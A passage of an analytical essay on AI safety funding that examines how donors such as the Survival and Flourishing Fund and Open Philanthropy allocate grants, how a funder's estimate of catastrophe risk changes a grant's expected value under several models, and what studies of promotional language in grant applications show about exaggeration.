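| Lightcone Infrastructure | 1,245 | 26 | 0 | 40 | 1,311 |
| RAND's technology and security centre | 274 | 749 | 0 | 0 | 1,022 |
| FAR.AI | 63 | 10 | 170 | 676 | 919 |
| GovAI | 0 | 7 | 318 | 431 | 756 |

Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project received SFF's largest recommendation of the round, and he publicly estimates the risk at 70%, so SFF was willing to fund a pessimistic forecaster. Neither PauseAI group is on the published list, though they may not have applied.

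Pessimists also helped choose the grantees. Two of the six main-track recommenders were Soares and Malo Bourgon, who both help lead MIRI. They could direct money to the AI Futures Project, though not to MIRI. SFF doesn't publish each recommender's share, so outsiders can't tell whether they did.

MIRI's row resembles the made-up round. The Freedom recommenders gave it over $1.5 million, but under the simulated average it got nothing, while GovAI, whose director once put the risk at 1% or less, got $431,000. But RAND, which isn't known for high risk estimates, also got nothing under the simulated average. The software also counts money that other recommenders have already given, so it may have assigned less value to another dollar for MIRI by the simulated recommender's turn. If the software treated Soares and Bourgon's missing scores for MIRI as zeros, that would also have lowered MIRI's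 average. The same uncertainty applies to a 2024 grant of $135,000 to a project called AGI Inherent Non-Safety. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), all of it came from the Freedom track.

SFF says its system is meant to favor projects that at least one recommender is excited about. It also lets recommenders publicly disown a grant. At least two did so for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, which was still recommended for $667,000. The simulated average directed only about 10% of the round's money.

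The recommenders' enthusiasm for pessimistic groups had limits. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) estimates where another $15 million would have gone. METR would have received $1.21 million, while the two pessimistic groups, the AI Futures Project and MIRI, would have received $220,000 and $160,000. So the recommenders thought these two groups already had most of the money they could use well, or at least preferred other uses for the additional money.

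### What recommenders have to please

SFF's method protects an unusual applicant from the other recommenders, but not from the donor's preferences. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, by a 2026 recommender, argues that recommenders compete to look good to the donor, which gives them a reason to recommend what the donor will like. If Tallinn found near-certain predictions embarrassing, an ambitious recommender might avoid applicants who made them. Habryka, who helped develop the method, replied that recommenders with different worldviews criticise one another's judgements, whereas a foundation's staff share a reputation and tend to present a united front to their donor.

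Tallinn's trust moves a lot of money. SFF had expected the three Freedom recommenders to direct $2–4 million in 2025, but they directed $13.99 million, nearly as much as the six main-track recommenders.

The curves can also misrepresent what recommenders think. In *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), the same recommender describes an experienced colleague whose curves implied that no applicant could use more than $1.7 million. The colleague changed some of the curves when challenged. The post adds that SFF has tried policies to avoid funding a large fraction of "advocacy" projects. Those policies would hurt a group campaigning for a pause, regardless of whether its leader puts the risk at 10% or 90%.

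How much a recommender's enthusiasm matters also depends on how much money is available. Mowshowitz wrote that in 2021 there was more money than good places to put it, so the test was "mostly pass or fail". An applicant only had to persuade someone that a grant was better than nothing. He also advised applicants to avoid associations that make people uncomfortable, so even SFF's recommenders cared about appearances. By 2026 he would have liked his choices to receive far more than the round could offer. When money is that short, an applicant has to beat other good applicants, and a recommender who is most persuaded by the most alarming case could make a real difference to who gets funded.

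### The dispute over Good Ventures' withdrawal

In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several areas, and Open Philanthropy announced it was withdrawing from some causes. Habryka called this description misleading and said Open Philanthropy had "blacklisted a number of ill-defined broad associations and affiliations". He said a group connected with the wrong ideas couldn't get money no matter how good its other work was.

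The difference matters for a group that, for example, both trains AI safety researchers and studies whether AI systems have minds. If Good Ventures only stopped funding the second subject, the group could still get money for the training. If Habryka is right, it would lose both, and other groups would learn to avoid people who study AI minds. One test is whether mixed groups kept their grants for the unaffected work. Habryka's example, AI Impacts, still had Open Philanthropy funding when he wrote. He only said he wouldn't be surprised if that funding ended because AI Impacts wanted to think about AI sentience.

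Habryka's list of people who could no longer get Open Philanthropy money for the work they thought most important includes Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo. It also includes Robin Hanson, an economist who has argued against Yudkowsky's account of the danger for years, and even Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy and had put the risk at a little over 10%. If Habryka is right about all of them, Open Philanthropy was avoiding something other than high risk estimates. Another participant suggested a more mundane explanation, that Open Philanthropy had only two grantmakers for technical AI safety and the field offered few exciting projects.

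The other main complaint was about politics. Habryka believed that Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center", because Moskovitz is active in the Democratic Party. Muehlhauser replied that Good Ventures' limits were much less strict than that, though they were fuzzy and might change. He pointed out that Good Ventures funds the Horizon fellows and other grantees who regularly work with Republicans, and that his team recommends right-of-center projects to other donors.

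How much this should reassure a conservative group depends on those other donors. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced in 2024, though he accepted that its share might be much lower for AI policy. Muehlhauser rejected the 95% figure, and it was out of date by 2025 in any case, since other donors gave over $200 million of the total of just over $1 billion. Habryka also noted, citing Muehlhauser's post, that outside donors turned down most of the grants referred to them, whereas Good Ventures approves nearly everything it is sent. A conservative group with a good proposal therefore had worse odds of being funded than a progressive one.

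Some of these groups did get funding. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank. SFF also supports work on enhancing human intelligence, another subject Habryka said Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund, and planned a separate 2026 round of $2–4 million for human self-enhancement.

Habryka had complained that Open Philanthropy couldn't speak openly about what it wouldn't fund, but this has become less true. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) tells potential donors that some conservative groups might do influential work on AI policy but "may not be a good fit for Good Ventures". It adds that right-of-center groups benefit from having right-of-center funders, and European groups from having European funders. A group's political identity can therefore determine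 which donor it should approach, regardless of its leader's view of the risk.

### How donors react to one another

Coefficient says that many of its best grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source such as Good Ventures. This gives other donors extra influence. If a group will take no more than half of its budget from Good Ventures, every dollar it raises elsewhere lets it accept another dollar from Good Ventures. In general, if the limit is a share *c* of the budget, each outside dollar lets the group accept another *c*/(1 − *c*) dollars, or about 67 cents at a limit of 40%. Coefficient's figure of roughly $1 therefore applies only when the limit is close to half and Good Ventures wants to give more.

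Coefficient has also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches. SFF made more use of matching in 2025, when about 28% of the money it recommended depended on grantees raising money elsewhere. MIRI had to raise $1.39 million to collect its full match. GovAI chose a match of 25 cents on the dollar, so it had to raise about $2.8 million to collect $696,000.

Matching can let one donor's preferences influence where another donor's money goes. Suppose a donor who favors groups that are pessimistic about AI risk gives $1 million each to two of them, and both accept no more than half of their budgets from Good Ventures. If Good Ventures approves of only one, that group can end up with $2 million, while the other has only the $1 million its pessimism attracted.

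Donors also do the opposite and give less when another donor gives more. One AI safety project was discussing a grant with Open Philanthropy in early 2023 when it received $200,000 through SFF. Open Philanthropy then agreed to fund the lower of the project's proposed budgets, minus the $200,000. Someone from the project thought this was unfair to SFF, because its money had in effect let Open Philanthropy spend $200,000 elsewhere. The person who made the story public initially said that Open Philanthropy had cut a grant it had already promised, then corrected this and apologised. An Open Philanthropy employee didn't recognise the case, but agreed that it isn't good to subtract another funder's whole contribution after committing to a grant.

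Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, had a similar experience and considered it extremely reasonable, because he was paying himself for a fixed period of research and didn't need extra money. Habryka prefers a compromise in which two funders each pay half of what they think a group should have. If one thinks it should have $300,000 and the other $500,000, the group gets $400,000.

These reactions make it harder to infer a donor's opinions from its grants. Suppose Tallinn liked Redwood and MIRI equally. Coefficient was already paying for Redwood, so his money would do more good at MIRI. According to *SFF is very suboptimal*, Good Ventures is often happy for other donors to skip the groups it fully funds and support good projects that it won't fund. SFF's list of grantees could look more pessimistic than Tallinn is simply because Coefficient had already paid for many of the less pessimistic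 groups.

Coefficient also says it can usually find outside donors opportunities that are 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. It has an interest in attracting donors, but if this is even roughly right, the limits on Good Ventures' funding leave some very good projects short of money.

### Shareholders of AI companies

In early September 2026 Smith reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both planned to go public later that year, which would make it easier for their founders and employees to turn shares into donations. Berger told him that giving by people enriched by the two companies could reach about $40 billion a year, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. That figure is based on an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the listings would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets, and on the assumption that donors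 would spend 10% of their assets each year. If they spent 5%, the total would be less than $20 billion a year.

The $40 billion would cover every cause, but if 5% of it went to AI safety, that would be $2 billion a year, more than Manifund's estimate for all the funders in its table in 2026.

Berger has "basically no idea" how these donors will behave, because they are separate individuals. Their careers offer some hints about their views of the risk. People who considered catastrophe nearly certain would have had a strong reason not to help build advanced AI, though some may have joined Anthropic because they expected others to build it anyway. Many presumably take the danger seriously, since Anthropic has always presented itself as concerned with safety. Amodei was a leading figure on the less pessimistic side of the split that Campos and Schiff describe. The typical donor's estimate seems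 most likely to fall between dismissal and near-certainty, but that range is wide.

Employees who own shares also have a more direct version of the conflict of interest that critics see in Moskovitz's Anthropic stake. They could lose a fortune if governments halted AI development, which gives them a reason to prefer safety research to a campaign for a pause. That reason weakens once they sell the shares or give them away. Some grantees, such as METR, won't take these employees' money.

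The OpenAI Foundation is a single institution, so its preferences could matter more than any one employee's. Berger says its interests overlap with Coefficient's, especially in what the foundation calls AI resilience. That category is broad enough for the foundation to make many grants without deciding how likely an AI takeover is, so a group that wants its money has little to gain from estimating a 60% chance of extinction.

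Busy new donors may not judge grantees themselves. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), Mowshowitz predicts that by default they will choose safe, easily understood options, or give their money to cautious organisations that all make the same mistakes. That would reward moderate claims, even if the donors were more alarmed than their advisers.

Habryka's new platform, *Lightcone Commons* (2026), uses a version of SFF's method for many donors at once. It is open to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year, with about $20 million planned for its first round. Donors who want the same project share the cost, and nobody can veto a recommendation. The platform pays evaluators 2% of the money they direct, so an evaluator who attracts $1 million earns $20,000. Evaluators therefore have a financial reason to appeal to donors, and if the new donors dislike extreme risk estimates, a pessimistic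 evaluator could attract less money.

The number of independent donors may matter more than the average donor's view. Suppose each donor has a 10% chance of supporting a certain pessimistic group. If twenty donors decide separately, the chance that at least one will fund it is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). The same arithmetic applies to a harmful project that most donors would be right to refuse, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

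But if all twenty follow the same adviser, the group's chance stays at 10%. Coefficient's partnerships team was already advising more than 20 individual AI safety donors in October 2025, and Smith describes Coefficient as a favorite of Anthropic's executives.

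## How a risk estimate changes the expected value of a grant

A higher risk estimate does not necessarily make a grant more valuable, because a grant is worth something only if it changes what happens. If a donor who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15%, as the Future Fund did, comes to believe that it is 90%, the donor may also come to think that no grant is likely to prevent it, and so may have no more reason to give to AI safety than before.

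*AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (Thornley, 2026) makes this point with a story. A Pascal's mugging is an offer of an enormous reward at a tiny probability, in exchange for something you have now. In the story, God will flip a coin at the end of time to send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell, and a stranger in an alley offers to make it land on heaven if you hand over your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but the offer is still bad because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin.

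Thornley thinks AI safety is a better bet than the stranger, because most people are only a few acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. A commenter replied that work meant to prevent a catastrophe also has a small chance of causing one, and that people in the field disagree about which projects do so. A funder therefore needs to subtract the chance that a project causes a catastrophe from the chance that it prevents one, then multiply the difference by the value that a catastrophe would destroy. A risk estimate can affect both numbers.

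### Cutting the probability or cutting the odds

In the simplest model, a grant reduces the risk *p* by a fixed fraction *f*. If a catastrophe would destroy value *V*, the grant is worth *f* × *p* × *V* in expectation, so doubling the risk estimate doubles the grant's expected value.

A model in which a grant cuts risk by a fixed proportion suits dangers that have to pass through several stages. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (Howes, 2021) describes a disaster that causes extinction only if it starts, spreads across the world and then kills everyone. The total probability is the product of the probabilities of these three steps. A grant that reduces the probability of any one step by a relative 1% therefore reduces the total by the same proportion, whether the total was 2% or 80%.

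The second model assumes that a unit of effort lowers the log-odds of a catastrophe by the same small amount, δ, at every level of risk. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), which are 1 at a risk of 50% and 99 at a risk of 99%. Taking the logarithm stretches out the differences near 0% and 100%. A unit of effort therefore lowers the probability by about δ × *p*(1 − *p*), and the grant is worth that reduction times *V*.

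Here is what two grants would do, one that cuts the probability by 1% and one that cuts the odds by 1%:

| Risk before the grant | *p*(1 − *p*) | Cutting the probability by 1% removes | Cutting the odds by 1% removes about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.01 points | 0.0099 points |
| 15% | 0.1275 | 0.15 points | 0.1275 points |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 points | 0.25 points |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 0.95 points | 0.0475 points |
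| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.99 points | 0.0099 points |

The models give nearly the same value for a grant when the risk estimate is 1%, but their values differ by a factor of 100 when it is 99%. Under the second model, a funder whose risk estimate rises from 15% to 50% should value the grant about twice as much. If the estimate then rises to 99%, the funder should value the grant at less than a tenth of its value at 15%.

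A risk estimate of 99% makes the grant worth no more than an estimate of 1% because in both cases the outcome is nearly settled. Suppose AI will be safe only if safety research reaches some unknown level. Someone who puts the risk at 1% thinks the field will almost certainly get there anyway, while someone at 99% thinks it will almost certainly fall far short, so neither expects one more project to make the difference. At 50%, the required level is probably close to what the field will achieve, so a bit more research has a much better chance of mattering.

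The exact numbers depend on the shape of the uncertainty. The formula *p*(1 − *p*) comes from a logistic curve, which makes a grant at 1% or 99% risk worth about a twenty-fifth of what it is worth at 50%. A normal curve would make it about a fifteenth. The formula also holds only for projects with small effects. A project that halved the odds would reduce a 99% risk to 98% and a 1% risk to 0.5%, so the reduction would be about twice as large under the pessimist's estimate as under the optimist's. At 50%, it would reduce the risk by nearly 17 percentage points.

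For technical research, the second model seems more realistic. A project can remove a tenth of a 1% risk by cutting the odds by about a tenth, but to remove a tenth of a 99% risk it has to divide the odds by twelve, and hardly anyone who believes in a 99% risk expects that of a research grant. One alignment researcher said a spectacular breakthrough might lower their own estimate from 20% to 10%, and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. Both odds fall by roughly the same factor, so the two would agree about how much progress the field had made. But the researcher would think the breakthrough had removed ten times as much risk as Yudkowsky thought it had.

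In both models, benefits increase smoothly with effort. The forum post *Existential risk* suggests that research might instead have to pass some threshold before money helps much. A funder who believed that would care more about how close the field was to the threshold than about whether the risk was 15% or 30%.

### How pessimism can shrink the future

So far *V*, the value that a catastrophe would destroy, has been the same at every level of risk. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that *V* should be lower if humanity faces a high risk in every century, because humanity then probably won't last long even if it survives one danger.

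*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) starts from a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. The model assumes that each century of human existence has the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*, and that nothing of value happens after extinction. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + …, which equals *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. The future is therefore worth four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 if it is 0.1%.

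If a project removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged, it raises the chance of surviving this century by *f* × *r*. Surviving is worth *v*/*r*, which includes this century and the expected future after it. The project's expected value is the product of the two, *f* × *v*, because *r* cancels out. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is therefore worth half a century's value, and so is halving it from 2% to 1%. When the risk is higher, the project removes more of it, but the expected future is shorter, and these effects offset each other exactly.

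If the project instead removes a fixed amount *d* of risk, it is worth *d* × *v*/*r*, which shrinks as *r* grows. Removing one percentage point from a 20% risk is worth 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 centuries. Removing one point from a 2% risk is worth 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 centuries, ten times as much.

The odds model doesn't favor high risk estimates here either. A grant that shifts the log-odds by δ lowers this century's risk by δ × *r*(1 − *r*). Multiplying by *v*/*r* gives δ × (1 − *r*) × *v*, which falls steadily as the risk rises instead of peaking at 50%. A grant at 99% risk is worth about a hundredth of the same grant at 1%.

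Thorstad considers several assumptions that might support the pessimist's case for reducing risk. Later centuries might be worth more than this one because more people will live in them and live better. That would make reducing risk more valuable, but the increase is far larger at the optimist's low risk estimate. If the value of a century grows linearly, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth half a century when the risk is 20% and 50 centuries when it is 0.2%. If it grows with the square of time, the same reduction is worth 4.5 centuries and 49,950 centuries, respectively. Thorstad also considers a project that removes a tenth of the risk from every future century, which would be worth only five-ninths of a century at a constant risk of 20%.

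He disputes the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, meaning that it is vastly more important than, say, fighting poverty, but he doesn't argue that it is worthless. A tenth of the value of a century would be an extraordinary return on any grant, so a funder could accept the whole model and still fund AI safety. But that funder would have no reason to pay extra for a higher risk estimate.

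### The reply that the danger will pass

The main reply is that risk won't stay constant. Many pessimists believe in a "time of perils", in which new technology makes this century and perhaps the next few very dangerous, but humanity can expect to be safe for a very long time if it survives them.

*High risk, low reward*, the later version of Thorstad's paper, uses an example to show why the length of the dangerous period matters. Suppose you have a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but will probably have a long and happy life if you survive. It would be worth spending a great deal to survive the weekend. If the same daily risk lasts all year, you will almost certainly die whatever you do, so you may as well enjoy yourself.

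In the formula, the dangerous period lasts *N* centuries, and the safe future after it is worth *V*ₛ. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is worth mainly *f* × *r*(1 − *r*)^(*N*−1) × *V*ₛ, plus a small amount for the dangerous centuries themselves. If the danger lasts two centuries at 20% risk per century and the risk then falls to 0.01% per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 160 centuries. (The paper's text gives 160 for a later risk of 0.1%, but the formula and the paper's table give 16 for that risk.) If the danger lasts fifty centuries, the same project is worth a tenth of a century.

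If the dangerous period ends with this century (*N* = 1), the value of the project is proportional to *r*, as in the first model, so a higher estimate makes the grant more valuable. With *N* = 2, the main term is proportional to *r*(1 − *r*), the same hump-shaped curve as in the odds model. In general, the main term peaks at a risk of 1/*N*. Someone who expects superintelligence either to kill everyone or to protect humanity from every later danger is assuming something close to *N* = 1. Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI ends the dangerous period because it raises too many other questions for one paper, but it is probably the case that matters most to an AI safety funder.

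The reply needs a lot to be true. Thorstad's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) lists the requirements behind the highest values:

- Risk is very high now, perhaps 10–20% this century.
- It falls sharply within a few centuries.
- It falls by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000.
- It stays that low, without exception, for something like a million or a billion years.

Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting such a large fall in risk are weak. Ord and others hope that humanity will become wiser, but they say little about how wisdom would reduce the risk that much. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies spend more on safety and eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technology, and that it assumes societies spend their money optimally. Rendall (2024), in *Space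 settlement and the time of perils*, suspects that humanity needs "a real game-changer" to survive in the long run.

When Thorstad presented *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* on a forum, critics thought constant high risk was the stranger assumption. One struggled to think of anything that faces about a one in four chance of death in period after period, since even prisoners on death row don't. Another pointed out that even a risk of 0.01% per century leaves humanity almost no chance of lasting ten billion years. Someone else replied that risk might rise and fall in regular cycles. The long stretch of low risk in the past would then suggest that each cycle is long, so the present danger could last a long time too.

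Chappell (2025) argues in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that the time of perils doesn't have to be likely, because even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high. With the figures above, a 1% chance that the project is worth 160 centuries adds 1.6 centuries to its expected value, which outweighs the tenth of a century it is worth if the danger never ends. A probability of one in 10,000 would add only 0.016 centuries. So with these numbers, the argument depends on whether the right probability is closer to 1% or to 0.01%, though a longer or richer future would reduce the probability it needs.

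Thorstad answered that a probability of 1% can't be assumed without argument. Countless stories about the distant future are possible, and most are incompatible with one another, so most must have very low probabilities. As an example, he invented one in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols forever. He also warned that longtermists (people who give great weight to the distant future) answer doubts about population size, ethics and decision theory in the same way, and that each such answer reduces the enormous value they started with. Chappell replied that the 1% was an illustration, that eternal carols are much less credible than the time of perils, and that Thorstad had treated "inconclusive" arguments as if they could rule the hypothesis out.

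Chappell seems right that a funder has to average over the possibilities rather than pick the most likely one. Thorstad seems right that somebody still has to defend the estimate. One commenter first objected that a vast future requires absurdly small risks in later centuries, then did the arithmetic and withdrew the objection. The risk only has to fall in inverse proportion to time, to about 1% in the hundredth century and 0.1% in the thousandth, which isn't absurd to expect of a civilisation that has already survived that long.

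### If only people now alive count

Lewis (2018) explains in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* that the usual argument for reducing existential risk assumes that creating a person who will have 50 happy years is just as good as giving 50 more happy years to someone who already exists. Many people disagree, and some think that only people who already exist count.

An AI catastrophe would still be terrible on that view because, as *Ethics of existential risk* points out, it would cut short the life of everyone alive. But *V* becomes the rest of about eight billion lives, which is enormous but not astronomical. Thorstad's problem mostly disappears, since almost no one alive today will live to face the next century's dangers. The value of a grant then depends on how effort reduces risk. A higher risk estimate raises that value under the first model but eventually lowers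 it under the second.

The cost of reducing the risk also matters much more to a funder who counts only existing people. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill suggested, as a lower bound, that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. That would save 80,000 existing people in expectation, at $12,500 each. The best health charities save a life for a few thousand dollars, so at that price they would be a better use of money than AI safety. If the chance were ten times higher, AI safety would cost $1,250 per life and would probably be the better use. A funder who counts trillions of future people can ignore this tenfold difference.

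On this view, delay is also harmful. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient, since everyone alive will die eventually and superintelligence might cure ageing and disease. Suppose someone has 40 years left and would get 1,400 if all went well. A 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, so the person would live longer in expectation even at a 97% risk of catastrophe. The highest acceptable risk in Bostrom's simplest model is about that high, although the model leaves out how unevenly the gains might fall and whether the thousandth year of life is worth as much as the first. High risks are still often worth accepting in his fuller models. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), the best strategy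 for many parameter settings is to move quickly to AI that matches people and then pause briefly before full deployment.

A funder who agreed with Bostrom would want to know how much risk a campaign for delay could remove per year. About 60 million people, or 0.75% of everyone alive, die every year. If superintelligence would have saved them all, each year of delay has to lower the risk by about 0.75 percentage points to break even in lives. A reduction that large is easy to believe if the risk is 50%, but much harder if it is 2%.

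### Research or a halt

Pessimists who think alignment research will almost certainly fail can respond to the odds model by funding campaigns to stop people from building superintelligence. A successful campaign would avoid nearly all the risk, however hard the technical problem turned out to be, so a campaign with a fixed chance of success removes a fixed fraction of the risk. The first model therefore applies to these campaigns, and the second applies to technical research.

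Two hypothetical grants are the same size. One pays for research that cuts the odds of catastrophe by 0.5%, and the other pays for a campaign with a 0.1% chance of bringing about a permanent halt.

| Funder's risk estimate | Risk removed by the research | Risk removed by the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.064 points | 0.015 points |
| 50% | 0.125 points | 0.05 points |
| 80% | 0.08 points | 0.08 points |
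| 95% | 0.024 points | 0.095 points |

A funder who puts the risk at 15% should clearly choose the research, and one who puts it at 95% the campaign. Under other assumptions, the switch would happen at a different estimate, or one grant might be better at every estimate. But as long as the two kinds of work follow these models, a higher estimate always makes the campaign look better relative to the research.

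A high risk estimate can redirect money without increasing the total, which gives applicants opposite incentives. If a funder's estimate rises from 50% to 95%, campaigners gain and technical researchers lose. If applicants adjusted their estimates to suit their own projects, campaigners would sound nearly certain of disaster and researchers would sound worried but hopeful. The same pattern would appear if everyone were honest, because people would choose work that fit their estimates. MIRI, for example, turned to policy after it lost faith in alignment research.

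Thorstad remarks in *High risk, low reward* that slowing the growth of technology may be the main way to reduce existential risk, which gives some support to pessimists who favor a halt. However, a campaign may win only a delay, and a permanent halt would give up whatever good superintelligence could do. People can also support a halt without a high risk estimate. Some who want a pause argue that the public would never accept even a 1% chance of death from any other industry. A critic replied that regulation of other industries is based on accident statistics, whereas the 1% for AI is a subjective guess.

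The pessimists' other answer is to plan for the worlds in which effort can matter. Suppose a 99% estimate combines a 98% chance that disaster is unavoidable with a 2% chance that the risk is 50%. Work is useless in the first case, so a funder should choose the project that would help most in the second. This gives a pessimist a way to choose between projects, but it doesn't make the grant more valuable. Under the odds model, the grant is worth 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005 per unit of effort, about half of what it would be worth if the risk were simply 99%.

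In "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", Yudkowsky wrote that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should try to maximise the log-odds of survival. He warned against relying entirely on one particular miracle, because the lucky break that comes is seldom the one people hoped for. A plan that needs five lucky breaks, each with an even chance, works only 3% of the time. He preferred work that would be useful if some unexpected good luck came.

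Log-odds make a poor final goal, though. Suppose one plan gives humanity a 0.5% chance of survival, and another is equally likely to give it a 0.1% chance or a 1% chance. The second plan is better because its overall chance of survival is 0.55%, but its average log-odds are lower. Yudkowsky accepted in the discussion that the final goal is absolute probability. He compared using log-odds to betting only part of your money on each bet when you expect more bets.

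In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish found Yudkowsky's framing depressing and borrowed another from card games, where an "out" is a card that could still win you the game. Some readers worried that this would encourage desperate or even violent plans. One said that you should play to your outs only if you are sure you know all of them, because otherwise a reckless move may throw away a game that was going better than you thought. A funder who takes that warning seriously would be wary of an applicant who is 99% sure of doom and wants money for a drastic last resort.

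### What a funder would want to hear

A funder who believes that each grant removes a fixed fraction of the risk would be the most pleased to hear a well-supported high estimate. If the funder tries to equalise marginal returns across causes, a higher estimate should lead it to move money from other causes into AI safety, but this would benefit the applicant's rivals within AI safety as much as the applicant.

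If the funder thinks in odds, an applicant for a research grant would do best to persuade it that the risk is about 50%. A researcher who says 99% would have to explain why the work isn't hopeless, and one who says 1% would have to explain why it is needed. The 2023 Open Philanthropy panel's estimates ranged from 5% to 50%. At 50%, any change in the estimate would have lowered the value of technical work. At 5%, a case for a higher risk would have raised it.

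A funder who accepts Thorstad's model with constant risk would like to hear that the risk is low, or at least that it soon will be. Its best applicant might think this century is dangerous but explain convincingly why later ones won't be. An applicant to a funder who counts only people now alive should say how many lives the project would save, how soon, and what harm any delay would do.

An applicant's risk estimate would probably sway any of these funders only a little, but the applicant usually knows more than the funder about how much the project would accomplish. If a funder comes to believe a project would accomplish twice as much, the value of that grant doubles under all of these models, while the value of rival grants stays the same.

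## What studies of research grant applications show about exaggeration

Outsiders rarely see the applications that AI safety funders turn down, so they can't easily check whether stronger claims raise more money. A few science funders and universities have let researchers study theirs. Most of these studies concern medicine, where an applicant can exaggerate by making a disease sound worse than it is or by promising more than the research can deliver.

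### Promotional words

Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)*, studied 901,717 abstracts from 1985 to 2020. All described projects funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, or related agencies. Two of the researchers read hundreds of examples of common adjectives in context. They counted an adjective as hype if applicants often used it where a neutral word, or no word, would have given the same information. Their list has 139 words, including "revolutionary", "robust", "talented" and "dire".

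In 1985, 72% of the abstracts contained at least one of these words, and by 2020 97% did. According to Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, the total more than doubled, from about 6,000 to 13,000 per million words. (A much larger figure, 1,378%, is the average growth of the 130 words that became more common. Rare words inflate it, such as "sustainable", which appeared only once in 1985.)

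Competition may explain some of the increase. The NIH also tells applicants that reviewers will score "significance" and "innovation", which gives applicants a reason to use similar words. But every abstract in the study came from a successful application. Rejected applications may have contained just as much hype, and Millar and colleagues say they can't tell whether it helped anyone get funded.

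Peng and colleagues compared funded and unfunded applications: 13,520 to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark, and 3,210 from one American university to the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF). They used the same list of promotional words and adjusted for the applicant's publications, citations and earlier grants, among other things. At the Danish foundation, each extra percentage point in the share of promotional words was associated with about 46% higher odds of funding. Their estimate for the two American agencies works out to about 34%.

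The median application contained only about 1% promotional words, so a one-percentage-point increase would double their share and raise the estimated chance of funding from about 15% to 20%.

*Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) found nearly the same relationship in over 11,000 funded and rejected medical applications. Most of the team and apparently most of the data were the same as in the earlier study, so this isn't really a second confirmation. The paper also gives the raw difference, which is tiny. Promotional words made up 1.02% of funded applications to the Danish foundation and 0.98% of rejected ones, a difference of about one word in an application of average length.

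Neither study shows whether the words caused the success. Applicants may use stronger words when their projects are better. Peng and colleagues did find more of these words in applications that combined earlier research in unusual ways, but that can't easily explain the link with funding, because the unusual applications to the Danish foundation were no more likely to succeed. Perhaps good writers, or applicants helped by an experienced grants office, use more of these words and also do other things that reviewers like. The word list is also crude, because it counts "international" and "first" even when an applicant is only describing an international project or its first year.

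To look for a causal effect, Peng and colleagues replaced promotional words with neutral ones, such as "revolutionary" with "different". When they replaced all of them, about nine in ten of the American applications scored as less positive in a software analysis, but no reviewer saw the altered versions. In Qiu and colleagues' main analysis, the applicant's past record mattered more than vocabulary. Academic performance and earlier grants accounted for most of the differences in success that the model could explain.

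### What applicants admit

In *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact?*, Chubb and Watermeyer (2017) asked 50 academics in Britain and Australia about the part of grant applications that predicted the social and economic benefits of the research. The academics described overstating those benefits, which Chubb and Watermeyer call "impact sensationalism" and blame on intense competition. The British funding agency later planned to drop these statements (Watermeyer, 2020, *Impact 'agenda' or impact 'phantom'?*).

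The interviews are good evidence that applicants feel pressure to promise too much, but they don't show that exaggeration wins grants, since someone who exaggerated and won might have won anyway. Researchers also describe the pressure differently. In early interviews for *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice*, mostly in Switzerland in 2017, many saw no direct connection between competition for grants and the kinds of misconduct on a standard list, though they had many other complaints about how competition affects science.

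Some applicants also exaggerate how certain they are to succeed. *Grant writing and grant peer review as questionable research practices* cites a study of German applications in which applicants worried more about making success look certain as grants became harder to win. Reviewers seem to prefer projects that are likely to deliver what they promise, so some applicants propose research they have already partly done. An AI safety researcher who exaggerated in this way would say that their method for controlling AI is very likely to work, which would be awkward to claim while also estimating a 95% chance of catastrophe.

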